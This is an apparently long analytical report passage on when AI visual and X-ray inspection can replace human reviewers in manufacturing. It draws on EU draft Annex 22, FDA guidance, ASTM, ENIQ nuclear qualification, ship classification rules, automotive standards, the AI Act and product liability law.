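Cast aluminium wheels fall between tubes and other castings in how hard they are to inspect automatically. Every wheel of one design has the same shape, and a machine can turn it to the same positions for each X-ray. But the spokes and hub appear in the image, and the software has to distinguish them from pores. Equipment makers sold automatic X-ray systems for wheels long before deep learning. Those sales alone don't establish whether wheel plants released accepted wheels without human review, or how many defects escaped, so wheels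 are weaker evidence than tubes.

The tube example shows that safety-relevant parts don't always need a human reviewer. It gives much weaker support for removing review from a trained model that must recognise many types of damage on a complicated surface. The brake caliper is a casting with holes, edges and machined faces, so inspecting it is more like inspecting the wheels than the tubes.

### Where plants kept people

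Some plants have introduced AI without giving it the final decision. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a pilot at Silverline, a kitchen-appliance manufacturer, in which a robot arm moves a camera over the product. Operators looked at the component 82% fewer times than before, which reduced their visual workload. If the plant still expects them to catch the machine's mistakes, it should also find out how many they now miss.

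Several operators felt less engaged in their work once the robot took over part of it, and they were cautious about leaving quality decisions to AI. The loss of engagement is worth taking seriously because students missed more defects when working after a robot.

At the chip company Amedac, engineers also decide what to do about defects. *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) describes software that marks defects in electron-microscope images and suggests what they are. Engineers see the marked area, the suggested name and a confidence score before they decide. The software also supports an audit log.

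People remain involved partly because current automatic systems are limited and depend on human feedback, which can itself be biased, according to *Semiconductor SEM Image Defect Classification Using Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025). The right answer can also be unclear. Chu and Chung report that the researchers who created a widely used collection of wafer maps had trouble labelling patterns that lay between two classes. A plant can't demonstrate a low error rate on such cases until its experts agree on what counts as an error.

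Companies that sell automation may still recommend relying on human judgement for real defects. Mycronic, which makes circuit-board inspection machines, says its deep learning system can remove 50 to 100% of potential false calls on the components it covers. But in EPP Europe's *Mycronic launches deep learning system for 3D AOI*, Clemens Jargon, a senior vice president at the company, calls human judgement "irreplaceable" for preventing actual defects.

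### What the successful cases share

In most of these cases, the machine took over a job that people had never done in full, such as reviewing every accepted circuit board, wafer image or grain of rice. An automatic system could therefore improve inspection even if it missed some defects, as long as it didn't weaken existing checks.

The machines also have narrow tasks. A tube tester compares an echo with an alarm level, and Rastatt's filter decides only whether a rejected board is a false call. People still handle boards the filter doesn't release, defects Intel's model can't classify confidently and tubes that set off the alarm. Later production steps can catch some mistakes. At Rastatt, Morlock says, a faulty board that an operator wrongly approves turns up later, at extra cost.

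These conditions make automation easier to justify, but they don't show that it has kept missed defects low. None of the accounts from Rastatt, Western Digital and Intel gives miss rates from before and after the change. Pfab and Rothering did measure missed defects on later factory data, and both models that had passed earlier tests failed on it.

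## What do regulators require for medicines and medical devices?

Medicine makers in Europe may soon have to measure how well an existing inspection works before a model can take it over. Siemens, Western Digital and Intel left this measurement out of their accounts. Under the draft EU rules, the model must do at least as well as the inspection it replaces. FDA, the US regulator, starts instead from what could happen to a patient if the software is wrong and nobody notices.

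### Frozen models only

The EU's draft rules are in *Annex 22*, a July 2025 text developed with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates. Once final, the annex would join the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. It covers trained models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Deciding whether a vial of injectable medicine is fit to use is clearly a critical use.

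Under the draft, manufacturers should make such decisions only with frozen models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. This excludes systems that keep learning on the line. It also excludes generative AI and large language models, so a plant could not let a general vision-language model accept or reject vials, however well it scored in tests.

It is unclear whether the draft allows the model on the pharmaceutical vial line. Ferrari and colleagues call the model generative because it redraws each picture, and the draft excludes generative AI without defining it. But the exclusion follows from the rule that identical inputs must give identical outputs, so a frozen model that redraws the same picture in the same way every time should presumably qualify.

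A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same image, but it can still accept a vial on one inspection and reject it on the next. This is because a camera never takes exactly the same picture of a vial twice. A particle floating in the liquid may be behind the label in one picture and visible in the next.

### Comparing a machine with inspectors

Under the draft's "No decrease" clause, a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the plant has to know how well that process performs. Makers of injectable medicines already face a similar rule in Annex 1, the EU's guideline for sterile products. Automated inspection has to perform at least as well as manual inspection, and plants should test the equipment with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals during each batch.

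Manufacturers commonly make this comparison with a method that Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published in 1980. It gives each vial a probability of rejection instead of labelling it good or bad, because the same inspector may reject a vial once and accept it the next time. A typical version has five steps:

1. The plant assembles a few hundred numbered vials, some good and some with particles, cracks or other defects.
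2. Five inspectors each examine every vial ten times, without knowing the earlier results.
3. Vials that the inspectors reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone".
4. The machine inspects every vial ten times.
5. The machine passes if its average rejection rate in the reject zone is at least as high as the inspectors', and it doesn't reject too many of the other vials.

A machine can outperform inspectors on average and still miss defects they usually catch. Suppose there are ten vials in the reject zone and inspectors reject them 85% of the time on average. A machine that always rejects nine of them and never rejects the tenth scores 90% and passes, even though inspectors rejected the tenth vial at least seven times out of ten. If that vial represents a whole type of defect, such as a dark particle against a dark stopper, the machine will miss that type every time. Under the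 draft annex, plants can address this by setting separate acceptance criteria for subgroups, including types and severities of defect.

The inspectors also determine which vials count. If they reject a vial with a hairline crack only 20% of the time, the vial falls outside the reject zone. A machine that rejects it every time doesn't score any higher for doing so, and may even appear to reject too many vials. The inspectors' own score in the reject zone can't fall below 70%, even if they miss most of the real defects. A plant should therefore also score both the inspectors and the machine against known defects that a laboratory or several experts have confirmed.

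Published error rates for AI can't replace this comparison. Ferrari and colleagues' error rate of 3 to 4% looks far better than the results of See's inspectors, but those inspectors weren't looking at vials. Applying Knapp's method to the 261 products in Ferrari and colleagues' test kit would require five inspectors to make a total of 13,050 inspections, which would take about 36 hours at ten seconds per inspection.

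The "No decrease" clause is harder to satisfy when a plant's current inspectors are better. If they catch 85% of a certain defect, the plant can show that a model does as well by testing it on 19 such defects without a miss. If they catch 99%, the plant needs 299. The draft sets no minimum detection rate, so a plant with poor inspectors could satisfy this clause with a poor model. Patients would be no worse off than before, but the comparison alone doesn't show that the inspection is good enough.

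The clause refers to the whole process, so a plant that removes a reviewer would presumably have to show that the machine alone performs as well as the machine and reviewer together.

### Testing a model under the draft

Much of the draft concerns test data. For a vial line, the main points would look like this:

| Draft provision | Example on a vial line |
|---|---|
| Cover all subgroups and rare variations | Separate results for cracks, particles and faulty stoppers |
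| Verify the labels | Several experts or a laboratory confirm what is wrong with each vial |
| Keep physical objects apart | A cracked vial used in training can't return in the final test |
| Restrict access | The people who train the model never see the test pictures |
| Record every use of the test data | An inspector can see that a model passed only on its fifth attempt |
| Justify exclusions | The plant can't quietly drop blurred pictures |
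| Avoid generated test data | Pictures of artificial cracks need a full justification |

In small companies, the same person may have to work on both training and testing. The draft allows this only if someone who has seen the test data does the training together with a colleague who hasn't.

Each subgroup needs enough data for "adequate statistical confidence", but PIC/S gives no figure. To show a 99% detection rate for each of ten defect types, a plant would need 2,990 defective vials and would have to detect every one. Some of those defects may occur only a few times a year. It would help if the final text stated how much uncertainty is acceptable for rare types.

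Plants should also record which features of a test image led to a decision, for instance with a heat map that highlights them. Someone then reviews these features before approving the results. This can expose a model that rejects cracked vials because of the tray visible in the image, since all the cracked vials in the training set came from that tray. Heat maps are less useful for a defect the model missed, since there may be nothing to highlight.

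For doubtful cases, the draft recommends logging the model's confidence scores and setting a threshold for them. If a score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model label the result "undecided". This recommendation is weaker than a requirement to send doubtful vials to a person.

After approval, the plant must consider whether to retest whenever the model, the surrounding system or the product changes. Scilife, a software vendor, gives the example of a vision system that inspects vials reliably for a year until a routine supplier update replaces its detection model. The plant has not validated the new model, even though the screen may look the same.

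Relying on a supplier's word can delay a product's approval. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarises a talk by Ib Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector who leads the drafting of Annex 22. Alstrup described a drug company that had accepted a cloud vendor's assurances about a critical system used in clinical trials. Inspectors found that nobody had validated the system, the vendor refused to deal with the auditors, and the product's approval came four months late.

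### Less testing, more review

The draft covers models that "assist or automate" a task, and one of its examples is a model that classifies products as accept or reject. It does not require a human in the loop for every AI decision, though people often describe it that way. Its general requirement for a human in the loop applies to generative AI in non-critical work, where qualified staff should make sure that the outputs are suitable.

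For critical uses, a human reviewer's duties depend on how thoroughly the plant has tested the model. If the model only provides input to an operator's decision and "the effort to test such model has been diminished", the plant has to describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records. This may mean that someone checks every output, depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had.

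In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari says a plant can test the model less if it documents and monitors the human reviewer. He thinks overseeing the reviewer is harder, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a reviewer is consistent.

Adding a human reviewer may not save much testing. Suppose a plant wants to show that no more than 1% of defects get through. If the model works alone, it must catch every defect in a test of 299 defective vials. With a reviewer, the plant might test the model on only 59, which is enough to show a detection rate of 95%, but it must then show that the reviewer catches at least 80% of the defects the model misses. That requires 14 missed defects, all caught by the reviewer. If the model misses one defect in 20, the plant needs about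 280 defective vials to find those 14. It saves a lot of work only if it can make vials that it knows the model will miss, or if it accepts weaker evidence about the reviewer than about the model.

Checking every output of the model would mean inspecting the accepted vials too. In the European Pharmacopoeia's manual method, an inspector looks at each container for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one. Ferrari and colleagues' line can handle ten vials a second, so a plant would need 100 inspectors to keep up with it. The only realistic option is therefore to test the model fully.

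A person who approves outputs one at a time can also miss an error that affects many of them. Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of production incidents, with the quality team approving each rating. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. At a packaging site, where familiar words such as "sterile" were missing, it never rated an incident above medium, although some deserved a high rating. Each rating looked plausible, and the team noticed the problem only when it compared several months of ratings by site. The draft therefore has plants monitor the model's performance and any drift in its input data.

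EU law still requires a Qualified Person, an expert named on the manufacturer's licence, to certify each batch before release. That person relies on the batch's records and doesn't look at each vial, so the certification isn't human review as defined here.

### An unfinished text

None of this is in force yet, as the annex was still a draft at the start of November 2026. The consultation closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), which then expected a final text by the end of 2026. By June, the planned publication date had moved to early 2027 (EMA, *Final Minutes*, 2026).

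The main dispute is about generative AI. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked the regulators to set conditions for models that keep learning or give variable outputs, instead of excluding them. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to hear from experts. The workshop's web page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions, including how much human oversight remains necessary when technical safeguards are in place, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards and oversight.

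In his talk, Alstrup set out three options for large language models: keep the exclusion, allow them with human oversight, or allow them with technical safeguards. He doubted that people can review large volumes of AI output effectively, since research suggests that reviewers become less vigilant, particularly when the AI is usually right. Cymek and colleagues' experiment with circuit boards points to the same problem. If the regulators choose human oversight anyway, they should require plants to measure how many of the model's errors their reviewers catch.

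The outcome matters much less for ordinary inspection models. A frozen model that produces the same output for the same image is within the draft's scope now and would stay there under all three options.

### Software that decides alone

FDA's advice for medical device makers is already final. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) appeared in February, replacing a September 2025 version. It covers software used in production, including AI. Its recommendations aren't binding, but US rules require manufacturers to validate such software for its intended use.

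FDA sorts software by the consequences of failure, and calls the process risk high if a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. It lists software that inspects products or determines their acceptability with "limited or no additional human awareness or review" as an example of what is generally high risk. An event can be foreseeable even if it is unlikely. For example, a power cut may be improbable on any given day, but a manufacturer can foresee that one will happen at some point.

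Two of FDA's examples differ only in whether a person checks the materials. In one, software reorders materials and delivers them to the production line, where a qualified person examines them before use. If the software sends the wrong material, that person should reject it, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the other, the software also checks the materials, without human review, so the manufacturer rates the risk as high.

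This reasoning assumes that the qualified person will catch the mistake. That may be reasonable for a drum with the wrong label, but a manufacturer that rates its inspection software as lower risk for the same reason should have evidence that its reviewers find the errors.

Some inspections are lower risk even without human review. A patient could be hurt if software passes a catheter with a hole in it, but passing a crooked logo on the box doesn't compromise safety, so the manufacturer can treat the logo inspection as lower risk even if no person looks at it.

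When process risk is high, a manufacturer should match its testing effort to the harm a faulty device could do, but it doesn't have to bring back human review. FDA suggests considering scripted tests, in which testers follow written steps and compare the results with expected ones. The plan for the most rigorous scripted tests includes detailed test cases and, where appropriate, independent approval. The record includes the result of each case, any failures and how the manufacturer resolved them, and who did the testing.

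A manufacturer can reduce this effort if other controls would catch the software's mistakes. For example, if every catheter later goes through a leak test, the camera inspection may need less evidence that it detects holes. Continuous monitoring of the software can also reduce the effort.

The guidance does not set an acceptable miss rate or the number of parts to test. Scripted tests suit conventional software, where one correct calculation is good evidence that the program will handle similar ones. But a trained model may reject 50 cracked catheters in a scripted test and still accept the next cracked one. A manufacturer therefore has to add its own statistical test for automated inspection.

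Certain devices, including many of the riskiest, need FDA approval before sale. Their manufacturers should generally also send FDA a 30-day notice if a change to production software could foreseeably compromise safety. Removing the only person who checks a safety-critical feature could well require such a notice.

### Influence and consequence

For drugs, FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for deciding how much evidence an AI model needs. The manufacturer defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

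The risk assessment combines model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious a wrong decision would be. Adding a human reviewer or another test can lower the influence, but it does not make a wrong decision any less serious.

One of FDA's examples is an AI camera system that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The manufacturer separately measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release. This additional evidence lowers the model's influence. An error could still be serious, since a vial with the wrong volume may lead to a wrong dose.

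The sample catches some faults better than others. A few vials are enough to show that a pump has underfilled the whole batch, but if only one vial in a batch of 10,000 is underfilled, a sample of 20 has a 0.2% chance of including it. The model's result is then practically the only evidence about that vial. The same caution applies when a reviewer signs off each result but almost always accepts the model's, because the model still has nearly all the influence.

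In June 2026, the FDA still listed the document as a draft, "not for implementation". A month later, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that leadership turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

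## What do standards and laws require for aircraft, nuclear and vehicle parts?

ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* covers "assisted" recognition, in which software helps judge X-ray images but a person makes the final decision. It doesn't cover "automated" recognition, in which an aerospace supplier would let the software make that decision by itself. ASTM doesn't specify the further tests that automated recognition may need.

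ASTM wants a supplier's qualification test to match the intended use, including the operator's input if an operator will be involved. Suppose the software finds 90% of flaws, and an operator who examines the whole image finds 70% of the ones it misses. Together they find 97%. If the supplier later removes the operator, the miss rate rises from 3% to 10%, but readers can't see this from a report that gives only the combined result. A supplier that hopes to remove the operator should record the software's results separately from the start.

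ASTM began revising its guide E3327/E3327M-21 in March 2024. *Revision of E3327/E3327M-21* (2024) proposes extending the guide from X-ray images to digital data from all test methods. The proposed title still refers to assisted recognition, and the stated purpose doesn't include decisions without human review. The 2021 edition is still listed in the contents of a 2026 ASTM volume distributed by the Japanese Standards Association.

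### Certified inspectors and aircraft parts

Aerospace inspectors qualify under NAS 410 in the United States or EN 4179 in Europe, which both set requirements for training, experience and examinations. A Level 2 inspector can accept or reject parts against written criteria, while a Level 3 can approve the procedures that other inspectors follow. These certificates are evidence of an inspector's competence, so a supplier that removes the inspector needs equivalent evidence about the machine. The supplier would still need experts to establish which test parts are actually defective, and ASTM lists certified Level 3s among those who can do this.

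Aviation authorities mostly supervise inspection through the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires an approved manufacturer to have a quality system that covers inspections and tests. Manufacturers pass requirements on to their suppliers through specifications and audits, so a supplier may need its customer's approval to change an inspection.

For engine parts whose failure could endanger the aircraft, such as turbine discs, the FAA also requires damage tolerance assessments, which cover what happens if a part enters service with a flaw. If one disc in 10,000 has a certain flaw and inspection misses 10% of such flaws, one disc in 100,000 enters service with it. A new inspection system that misses 20% doubles that number. An engine maker therefore needs to know how the system's miss rate varies with flaw size to judge whether the part's approved life is still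 safe.

### How nuclear inspections qualify

ENIQ's guidance for Europe's nuclear industry covers four roles for machine learning, the last of which is to replace the human analyst entirely. ENIQ bases qualification on a written case that the inspection works, called a technical justification, and usually on practical trials as well.

The written case is necessary because trials rarely contain enough flaws to demonstrate a high detection rate. If an inspection finds all 20 flaws in a trial, the zero-miss formula supports a detection rate of only 86%. ENIQ adds other evidence, such as laboratory studies, mathematical models, field experience and physical reasoning. For example, if ultrasound detects a small crack at an awkward angle, physics may show that a larger crack at an easier angle would return a stronger echo.

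That argument is weaker for a trained model, because the model won't necessarily recognise a stronger echo. ENIQ expects the case for machine learning to depend more on experiments than on physical reasoning. It warns that a model may miss an indication that a human inspector would consider relevant, and treats this as a sign of overfitting, where the model fits its training examples too closely. The hardest flaws in the trial may therefore have to include types that were rare in the training data, even if they are physically easy to detect.

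Conventional qualification uses open trials to test the inspection procedure and blind trials to test whether inspectors can find flaws without knowing where they are. For machine learning, ENIQ also recommends changing the trials, by combining the two into one blind trial. In its example, the system passes if it finds every flaw at or above the target size. The trial may also include smaller flaws, which the system doesn't have to find, to show how much margin it has.

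To keep such a trial blind, ENIQ wants staff to hide the identification marks on test pieces, supervise the trial continuously and prevent data from leaving the site, especially when the equipment has electronic memory. If a vendor trained its next model on the trial data, the same pieces would no longer provide a fair test.

ENIQ treats a frozen model as ordinary inspection software, so nobody has to justify every parameter. Certificates for equipment and procedures can remain valid indefinitely if nothing changes, whereas ENIQ recommends time limits on certificates for people. An unchanged model can still perform worse if the parts change, so the plant has to update the evidence when the component changes or field experience contradicts the qualification results.

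If a system detects cracks well but can't measure them accurately enough, its certificate has to state this. Where the law requires qualification, the regulator decides whether to approve the inspection, even if the system has a certificate.

Qualification also applies to software that only assists inspectors. The programme for the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing's *Workshop on requirements for regulatory, insurance and legal acceptance of automated decision-making* lists a talk from SQC in Sweden on qualifying a procedure that uses an AI tool to help detect flaws.

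### Matching evidence to consequences

ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) recommends grading inspections, typically on three levels, so that not every routine inspection needs a full qualification. The level depends mainly on how important the component is to safety and how much the plant relies on the inspection to confirm that the component is sound. The table compares the lowest and highest levels.

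| | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | General results from similar inspections, at its simplest a short statement | Extensive evidence about this inspection |
| Test pieces | Flat plates with simple notches may be enough | Replicas of the component with realistic flaws |
| Conditions that could affect the result | Existing evidence can cover some of them | Rigorous justification for all of them |
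| Independence of the assessors | Less | More |

A weld around a reactor vessel would probably belong at the top level. Within the same level, a difficult or new inspection method needs more work than an established one. This matters for machine learning because most plants have little experience with it.

ENIQ describes risk as the probability of failure multiplied by its consequence, much like the expected loss in the caliper calculations. But it also allows a high level when the consequence is very severe, even if the probability is so low that the calculated risk is small. This is a sensible safeguard because the estimated probability of a disaster, and therefore the calculated risk, could be badly wrong.

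The bottle caps would need little formal qualification on this scale. The caliper's level would depend partly on whether a later test reliably finds the dangerous cracks, because the camera would then matter less to drivers' safety. If the camera is the only check for those cracks, both of ENIQ's main factors suggest a high level.

ENIQ wrote these principles for operating nuclear plants, where the operator sets the qualification level and a separate qualification body decides what evidence to require. When a manufacturer adopts the principles, ENIQ expects it to take over many of the operator's responsibilities. A caliper factory could then set the level for its own inspection and also choose the panel that assesses it, so its customers would have good reason to ask for an independent panel.

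A factory also has fewer chances to catch a defect it missed. A nuclear plant inspects many components repeatedly, so it may find a missed crack at the next inspection, but a caliper normally passes the factory's camera only once.

### Ship classification

Classification societies set technical rules for ships and check that builders and owners follow them. Lloyd's Register, one of these societies, has published advisory guidance on AI in non-destructive testing, which leaves responsibility for the results with qualified people and organisations. Under this guidance, a shipyard can't pass responsibility for a missed crack to the software, though an inspector doesn't have to look at every image.

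Peter Amin of Lloyd's Register quotes a requirement that advanced testing methods go through a qualification programme and demonstrate "reasonable equivalence" to existing methods. This resembles the comparison in Europe's draft rules for medicines, but people could disagree about what counts as "reasonable", for instance if a machine finds more pores but fewer cracks than the old method.

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) defines five degrees of automation for marine and offshore uses:

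| Degree | The system's part in the decision |
|---|---|
| A0 | Takes no action |
| A1 | Gives analyses or recommendations |
| A2 | Makes decisions that an operator must approve |
| A3 | Makes decisions without approval and always informs the operator |
| A4 | Makes decisions without approval and informs the operator only in an emergency |

Human review ends between A2 and A3, because a message about every accepted part doesn't mean that anyone examines it.

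Bureau Veritas guidance separately defines four degrees of human oversight. At the lowest, people can't control or monitor the system and intervene only after an incident. The guidance also recommends that operators be able to stop or override a system at any time, which is hard to reconcile with that lowest degree. A factory that removes human review should follow this recommendation, since people can keep a stop button without checking every part.

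Bureau Veritas also recommends that people cross-check critical outputs and that the company monitor how much operators rely on the system. This monitoring would help reveal a reviewer who approves everything.

### Car parts and military parts

Carmakers usually require their suppliers to follow IATF 16949, the industry's quality standard. It has specific requirements for special characteristics, which include features that can affect safety or compliance with regulations. A supplier has to identify these in its risk analysis and list the controls for them in a control plan. The standard doesn't generally require a person to inspect each one, although an individual carmaker can set stricter requirements.

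Suppliers have to study how reliable their measurements and inspections are. In a common study of accept-or-reject decisions, three people each judge 50 parts three times. As a guideline, the US car industry's manual on measurement systems considers an inspector acceptable if they miss no more than 2% of defective parts. If 25 of the 50 parts are defective and a machine catches all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 11%, however often it judges the same parts. To show that its miss rate is no higher than 2%, the machine would have to catch every defect in a set of 149 defective parts.

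IATF 16949 also requires suppliers to regularly test error-proofing devices, which prevent or detect mistakes in production. These tests use a real or simulated failure, and the supplier needs a plan in case the device doesn't respond. If the caliper camera serves as such a device, the supplier has to test it this way, for instance with challenge parts. The supplier also has to list any approved backup methods, such as human inspection while the camera is out of order.

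Under the production part approval process, another system common among carmakers, suppliers generally tell the customer about a new inspection technique and should have evidence that it gives equivalent results. A caliper maker therefore can't stop human review before telling the carmaker.

Some vehicle rules depend on who performs the check. In 2017, Nissan recalled about 1.2 million cars in Japan because technicians without the required certification had carried out final inspections. A manufacturer working under such a rule can't replace the inspector with a machine unless the rule allows it, even if the machine detects more defects.

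In US military purchasing, MIL-STD-1916 makes automated screening or a fail-safe manufacturing operation the default for critical characteristics. The severe consequences of a defect are therefore not always a reason to prefer a human inspector.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can qualify because it is used in a listed area, such as employment or critical infrastructure. It can also qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by EU product-safety law and needs a third-party assessment.

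The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed the definition of a safety component. It now excludes AI used only for aspects of quality control that don't affect safety, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The cap factory's camera is therefore not high-risk if it only checks lemonade bottles for leaks.

The caliper camera is harder to classify. A safety component is part of a product or of an AI system, and the camera stays in the factory, so on this reading it isn't a component of the caliper or the car. But the new text also treats any AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, and a camera that accepts cracked calipers could endanger people. The European Commission's example is AI that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles, which can be a safety component even if its maker intended it to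 improve efficiency. That system works inside the lift, so the example doesn't settle the question for a factory camera.

For calipers, the answer makes little practical difference, because the act leaves most requirements for motor vehicles to separate vehicle law. It treats civil aircraft and marine equipment the same way, and now also machinery, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission will add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules.

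The wording matters more for products such as lifts and pressure equipment, to which the act's own requirements can apply. The more natural reading is that most factory inspection systems are not high-risk, because they aren't part of the products they inspect. But if a court decided that a factory camera was a safety component of the lift brakes it inspects, the camera's supplier could face the full set of duties.

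A supplier that describes its system as a quality tool may still have these duties. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the omnibus's official text, lets the provider determine a system's intended purpose. But the separate test of whether a failure would endanger people doesn't depend on that purpose.

Inspection systems inside an operating nuclear plant may count as high-risk, because the act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components used in supplying electricity. Keeping a human analyst wouldn't change the classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system in a listed area is high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The draft appeared in May, before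 the omnibus changed the definition of a safety component. For production software, by contrast, FDA allows a qualified person's check to lower the risk rating.

For high-risk systems, the act requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits, recognise their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each result, so a factory could meet these requirements without having anyone examine every accepted part.

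According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas are currently set to apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply had appeared, covering quality management, and the rest were still in development.

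### Product liability from 9 December 2026

Under product liability law, a manufacturer's responsibility depends mainly on whether a product was defective and caused harm, and much less on whether a person or a machine inspected it. If a cracked caliper injures a driver, the manufacturer can be liable even if it wasn't careless, so it can't defend itself simply by showing that a person approved the part.

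The EU's new Product Liability Directive keeps this principle and makes it easier for injured people to prove their case. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) clarifies that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products. EU countries must write the changes into their own laws by 9 December 2026.

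Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. In some circumstances, a claimant will only have to show that a defect was likely for the court to be able to presume it. The court can also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence it was ordered to produce.

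Such an order is likely to target inspection records. The caliper plant might have to hand over the picture of the broken part, its defect score, the threshold used that day and the results of recent challenge tests. A score of 0.49 against a threshold of 0.50 could help persuade a court that a crack was likely, though it wouldn't prove there was one. A clear picture of an undamaged caliper could help the manufacturer.

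Injured people generally have up to ten years after a product enters the market to start a claim, and up to 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. The caliper factory makes about 500,000 calipers a year, so at 10 megabytes of pictures per caliper, ten years of records would take about 50 terabytes. Storing them would cost little compared with a serious lawsuit.

The directive also no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. The old rules allowed a cap of €70 million or more. This matters for automated inspection because a machine that misses one type of crack may miss it in every caliper from a damaged mould.

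The new rules treat inspection software as a product, so an injured driver might also try to sue its supplier. The driver would have to connect a defect in the software to the injury. That could be difficult if the machine performed as well as promised and the caliper was one of the few defective ones it was expected to miss.

Other laws may still treat human and machine decisions differently. BINDT (2022) reports that an industry workshop called for action on the "regulatory distortions" this causes. If a rule accepts an inspector's signature without evidence of how many defects that inspector misses, but requires a machine to be tested on hundreds of parts, a plant may keep the less reliable check because it is easier to justify.
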